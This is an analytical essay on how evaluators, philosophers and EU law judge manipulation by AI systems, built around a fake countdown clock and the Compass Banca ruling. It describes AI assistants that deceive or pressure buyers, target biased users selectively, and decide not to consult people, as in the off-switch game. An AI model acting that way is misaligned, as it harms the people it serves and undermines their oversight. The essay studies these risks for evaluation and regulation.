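Suppose a shop uses a fake countdown clock to hurry buyers. A perfectly rational buyer who knows how the shop behaves learns nothing from the clock and ignores it. An equally rational buyer who wrongly assumes that such clocks are accurate will order at once. An evaluator would then find that the shop's lie worked without any error in the buyer's reasoning.

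The noisy buyer makes a mistake 18 per cent of the time with or without the clock, so the clock does not cause the mistakes. If hurrying makes buyers choose less carefully, the clock does cause mistakes, but it leads some buyers to order at once when they shouldn't and others not to when they should. A buyer who would be €5 better off ordering at once would do so only 68 per cent of the time instead of 82. With equal numbers of both kinds of buyer, the clock would not increase immediate orders, and this model could not explain why a shop would use one.

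Only the last model identifies an error that the shop can exploit. But sales figures could not distinguish this biased buyer from a noisy buyer who has been deceived into believing that q is 0.8, since both order 65 per cent of the time. To distinguish them, the evaluator could tell some buyers that the clock restarts. The deceived buyer would then go back to ordering 18 per cent of the time, while the biased one would stay at 65.

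### What the definitions require

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Taken literally, bypassing reason means influencing a choice without any deliberation, for example with a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink. To represent this, a response model must let the AI's action affect the person's choice without acting through their beliefs or values, which neither perfect rationality nor the Boltzmann rule allows. The literal reading also excludes most everyday manipulation, such as guilt trips, because people think about whether to give in to them.

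A popular alternative, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. An evaluator can measure this by comparing the influence on people who don't know what the AI is doing with the influence on people who do. None of the prosecutor's influence on the rational judge is hidden, because she knows how his investigation works. The deceived buyer's response disappears once he learns that the clock restarts. For the biased buyer, the answer depends on whether the definition requires the fake clock or its effect on her to be hidden, because she may know that the clock is fake but not that it affects her.

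The hidden-influence account has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which are hard not to notice.

On the trickery account, manipulation gives people faulty states of mind, including but not limited to false beliefs. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defends a version in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. For example, the person's fear may be out of proportion, or their attention may be on something that hardly matters. An evaluator therefore needs two models of the person, one that predicts their state of mind and one that gives the ideal. For beliefs, the ideal could be Bayes' rule with a correct account of how the AI behaves. By that standard the prosecutor does not trick the judge, because the judge's belief of 50 per cent after a "guilty" report is accurate. There is no comparable formula for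 the right amount of fear.

Pressure is different because it also works on perfectly rational people. Suppose the assistant keeps sending reminders until the buyer orders, and each one annoys him as much as losing €1. A rational buyer who expects six reminders will order at once, because waiting is otherwise only €5 better for him. So a study that assumes perfect rationality can still find some manipulation, if pressure counts. Noggle's more recent account, which the encyclopedia also covers, treats acting against one's own better judgement as the mistake that manipulative pressure causes. The rational buyer makes no such mistake, so finding manipulation under that account again requires a model of someone who thinks waiting is better but orders anyway.

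Other philosophers look mainly at the influencer. Michael Klenk holds that manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal good reasons to the other person. An evaluator could test this by checking whether the assistant shows the clock regardless of when the discount ends, which requires little knowledge of buyers. This approach suits systems that have no theory of human weakness, such as the encyclopedia's example of an algorithm that tries many versions of a web page and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as purchases. The algorithm could settle on a fake clock without anyone having intended to deceive, and the result might not count as manipulation under accounts that require a conscious intention.

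Shlomo Cohen doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation, and treats it as a matter of degree across several features. Following Cohen, an evaluator could report how hidden an influence is, which weakness it exploits and whether people want its effects, without combining these into a single verdict. Each finding would still depend on a model of how people respond.

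### Four questions about an AI system

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They organise possible definitions around incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but do not settle on one.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking for a path from the system's action, through the person, to the reward. Whether the path exists depends on how people are assumed to respond. For example, an assistant that earns money from sales gains from showing a fake countdown clock only if buyers are biased enough to respond to it. Even a system with an incentive may not act on it, because it may have had too little training to discover how.

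Intent depends on the AI's own model of people. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues review, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An assistant that assumes buyers are perfectly rational would not foresee any sales from a fake countdown clock. If it showed one and biased buyers responded, it would have influenced them without intending to, even though an evaluator with a better model could have predicted the sales.

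To measure covertness, researchers could ask people whether they noticed what the system was doing. But the question may prompt people to say yes, and they may be wrong about how the system works. Carroll and colleagues suggest using people's understanding of the system as a rough substitute. They consider covertness a likely requirement for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but do not agree. They would therefore class an assistant that nags openly as coercive, but it would count as manipulative on the pressure account.

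Identifying harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. One simple approach treats any significant change in a person as harmful, but people change anyway, and a news service is supposed to change what its readers believe. Another approach estimates how people would have changed without the system. The evaluator must still judge which changes are bad, and that judgement depends on what the evaluator thinks people want. For example, an evaluator who took every order as proof that the buyer preferred to order at once would conclude that a countdown clock shown to buyers harmed nobody.

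Leaving out any of these conditions can make the definition too broad. Without the intent condition, a system that did something harmful and covert once while trying actions at random could count as manipulative. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm, which would include a tutoring program that arranges maths exercises to improve students' understanding. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could also ask users what they want, such as how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. Evaluators would then rely less on inferring preferences from behaviour, though users' answers may conflict with the platform's interests.

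### The average consumer

European consumer law also relies on an assumed person. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would have. This definition combines Dahl's comparison with a condition about reasoning. The directive describes the average consumer as reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, taking account of social, cultural and linguistic factors. National courts decide how this person would typically react and do not need a statistical test.

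In 2022, Italy's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether this person can have cognitive biases. The case, *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024), concerned a bank that offered personal loans together with insurance against unrelated risks. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority thought the presentation made it seem compulsory and fined the bank €4.7 million.

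The authority had wanted customers to wait seven days between signing the loan and signing the insurance. The bank offered instead to let customers sign both together. It would then contact them a week later to ask whether they wanted to keep the insurance, and would pay the premium for that week itself. A perfectly rational customer should end up with the same insurance under either arrangement. Someone who tends to stick with what they have already signed would be more likely to end up with the insurance under the bank's version.

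On 14 November 2024, the Court kept the existing definition of the average consumer but held that this definition does not rule out biases that impair a person's ability to decide. A national court must still establish that, in the specific circumstances, the practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. A risk of bias is not enough. The directive does not protect people from practices that would mislead only someone very credulous.

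Emiliou had gone further when he advised the Court in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*. According to Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, he argued that the average consumer is not the perfectly rational *homo economicus* of economic theory, and that consumers who always acted rationally would not need this protection. The Court's judgment does not rely on that contrast. Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a cautious update with a rather high threshold, and expect national courts to apply it differently.

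The Court also held that offering the loan and the insurance together is not automatically unfair. The practice is aggressive only if the bank also uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, and framing alone does not amount to pressure. The Italian court still had to decide whether the practice was misleading. In effect, the Court separated pressure from trickery, as many philosophers do.

The directive lists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so judging them doesn't require a model of how people respond. One is falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush people into a decision. A fake countdown clock used this way is therefore unlawful even if every buyer is perfectly rational and ignores it.

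An accurate countdown clock is a harder case. Suppose a €5 discount really ends in ten minutes, and the baseline is a line of text that states the deadline. Ordering at once is now €1 worse than waiting. With either the text or the clock, perfectly rational buyers wait, and noisy buyers order at once 43 per cent of the time. But if a running clock makes the loss of the discount feel twice as large, noisy buyers who see it order at once 77 per cent of the time, an influence of 0.34. After Compass Banca, a court could take that bias into account, but it would need good evidence that reasonably careful people have it and that its effect is large enough.

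*Who is the average consumer? (2024)*, a comment on the judgment, argues that experiments cannot settle this question, because a court is also deciding how much protection consumers should get. Davola (2025), in *Towards the “real” consumer*, uses experiments to compare the legal benchmark with how people behave. Such experiments can show how common a bias is, but not how common it must be before a reasonable person is allowed to have it.

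Averages are also a problem when an AI can choose whom to influence. If a fifth of buyers have the bias, the honest clock's average influence is 0.07, which a court might think too small to matter. An assistant that learned who responds to clocks could show them only to that fifth, raising the average influence on those who saw one to 0.34. The directive partly addresses this by using the average member of a group when a practice is aimed at that group. According to the statutory text in Better Regulation's *Meaning of "average consumer"*, British law does something similar for groups that are particularly vulnerable to a practice, if the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the vulnerability. A trader whose system predicts each customer's reactions would struggle to argue that those reactions were unforeseeable.

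### The AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if a system's aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation and distort behaviour with similarly harmful results.

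These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Unlike the consumer directive, Article 5 refers to the behaviour of a person or a group of persons rather than the average consumer. An evaluator might therefore have to consider a biased individual even if most people would ignore the same message. But ordering headphones a few hours too early does not meet the requirement of significant harm, so the clock would probably fall outside the ban whichever response model a court used. The ban could cover the same technique if it led someone to take out a ruinous loan.

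The Act does not define "manipulative", so the word's meaning depends heavily on interpretation. The European Commission approved draft guidelines on 4 February 2025, and its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are dated 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The guidelines' example of a subliminal technique is images or text that flash up during a video too briefly for people to notice consciously, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. A model of a perfectly rational person does not include such effects, so an evaluator who relied on one could not detect a technique that the Act names.

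### Weak people and strong people

Evaluators who assume that people are biased can dismiss any choice they dislike as the product of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of this objection that Sarah Skwire raised about a book on manipulative marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. Skwire suggested that they called certain sales practices manipulative because they thought the resulting choices were too irrational to explain any other way. The idea that manipulation undermines people's autonomy can then become a reason to overrule them, especially if they are not in an elite.

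A buyer who sees the honest clock and orders at once may have a bias, or may dislike spending an evening comparing headphones. If comparing them is worth only €3 to her, ordering at once to save €5 is the right decision. Armstrong and Mindermann's work implies that her choice alone does not show which explanation is correct. The evaluator can compare her response to the clock with her response to the line of text, which gives her the same information. If she orders equally often with both, there is no sign that the clock exploits a bias. If she orders more often with the clock, a dislike of comparing headphones cannot explain the difference. The clock might still have helped her by reminding her of a deadline she cared about, so the evaluator should also ask whether she was glad she ordered.

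An evaluator who assumes that every buyer is perfectly rational will find that the honest clock has no influence, so the buyers who do respond to it will get no protection. Hinrichs and De Hert report that some scholars want the law to treat everyone as vulnerable, particularly online, where systems can detect people's weaknesses or create them.

A remedy can sometimes protect biased people with little harm to others. Suppose that banning any notice of the deadline would cost each unbiased buyer 10 cents on average, because some would miss discounts they wanted. The clock costs each biased buyer 34 cents on average, so the ban would do more good than harm only if more than about 23 per cent of buyers were biased. Replacing the clock with a line of text would remove its effect on biased buyers and still tell everyone else the deadline. The evaluator could therefore prefer the text without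 knowing how many buyers were biased, as long as the clock had no other benefits.

An AI assistant has to list some tariff first, but that does not entitle it to choose the order that best exploits a household's habits. Defenders of nudges often point out that someone has to choose how to present the options anyway. A surgeon, for example, must mention either a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate first. But in the encyclopedia's analogy, a passenger on a crowded train will inevitably bump into people, and may not use this as an excuse to push a rival out of the door.

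The paternalism objection is stronger when the AI, rather than its evaluator, assumes that people are weak. An evaluator who assumes this will look harder for manipulation, but an AI may decide not to ask people at all, as in the off-switch game. A cautious designer might therefore test an assistant against biased users without letting it use their biases as a reason to decide for them.
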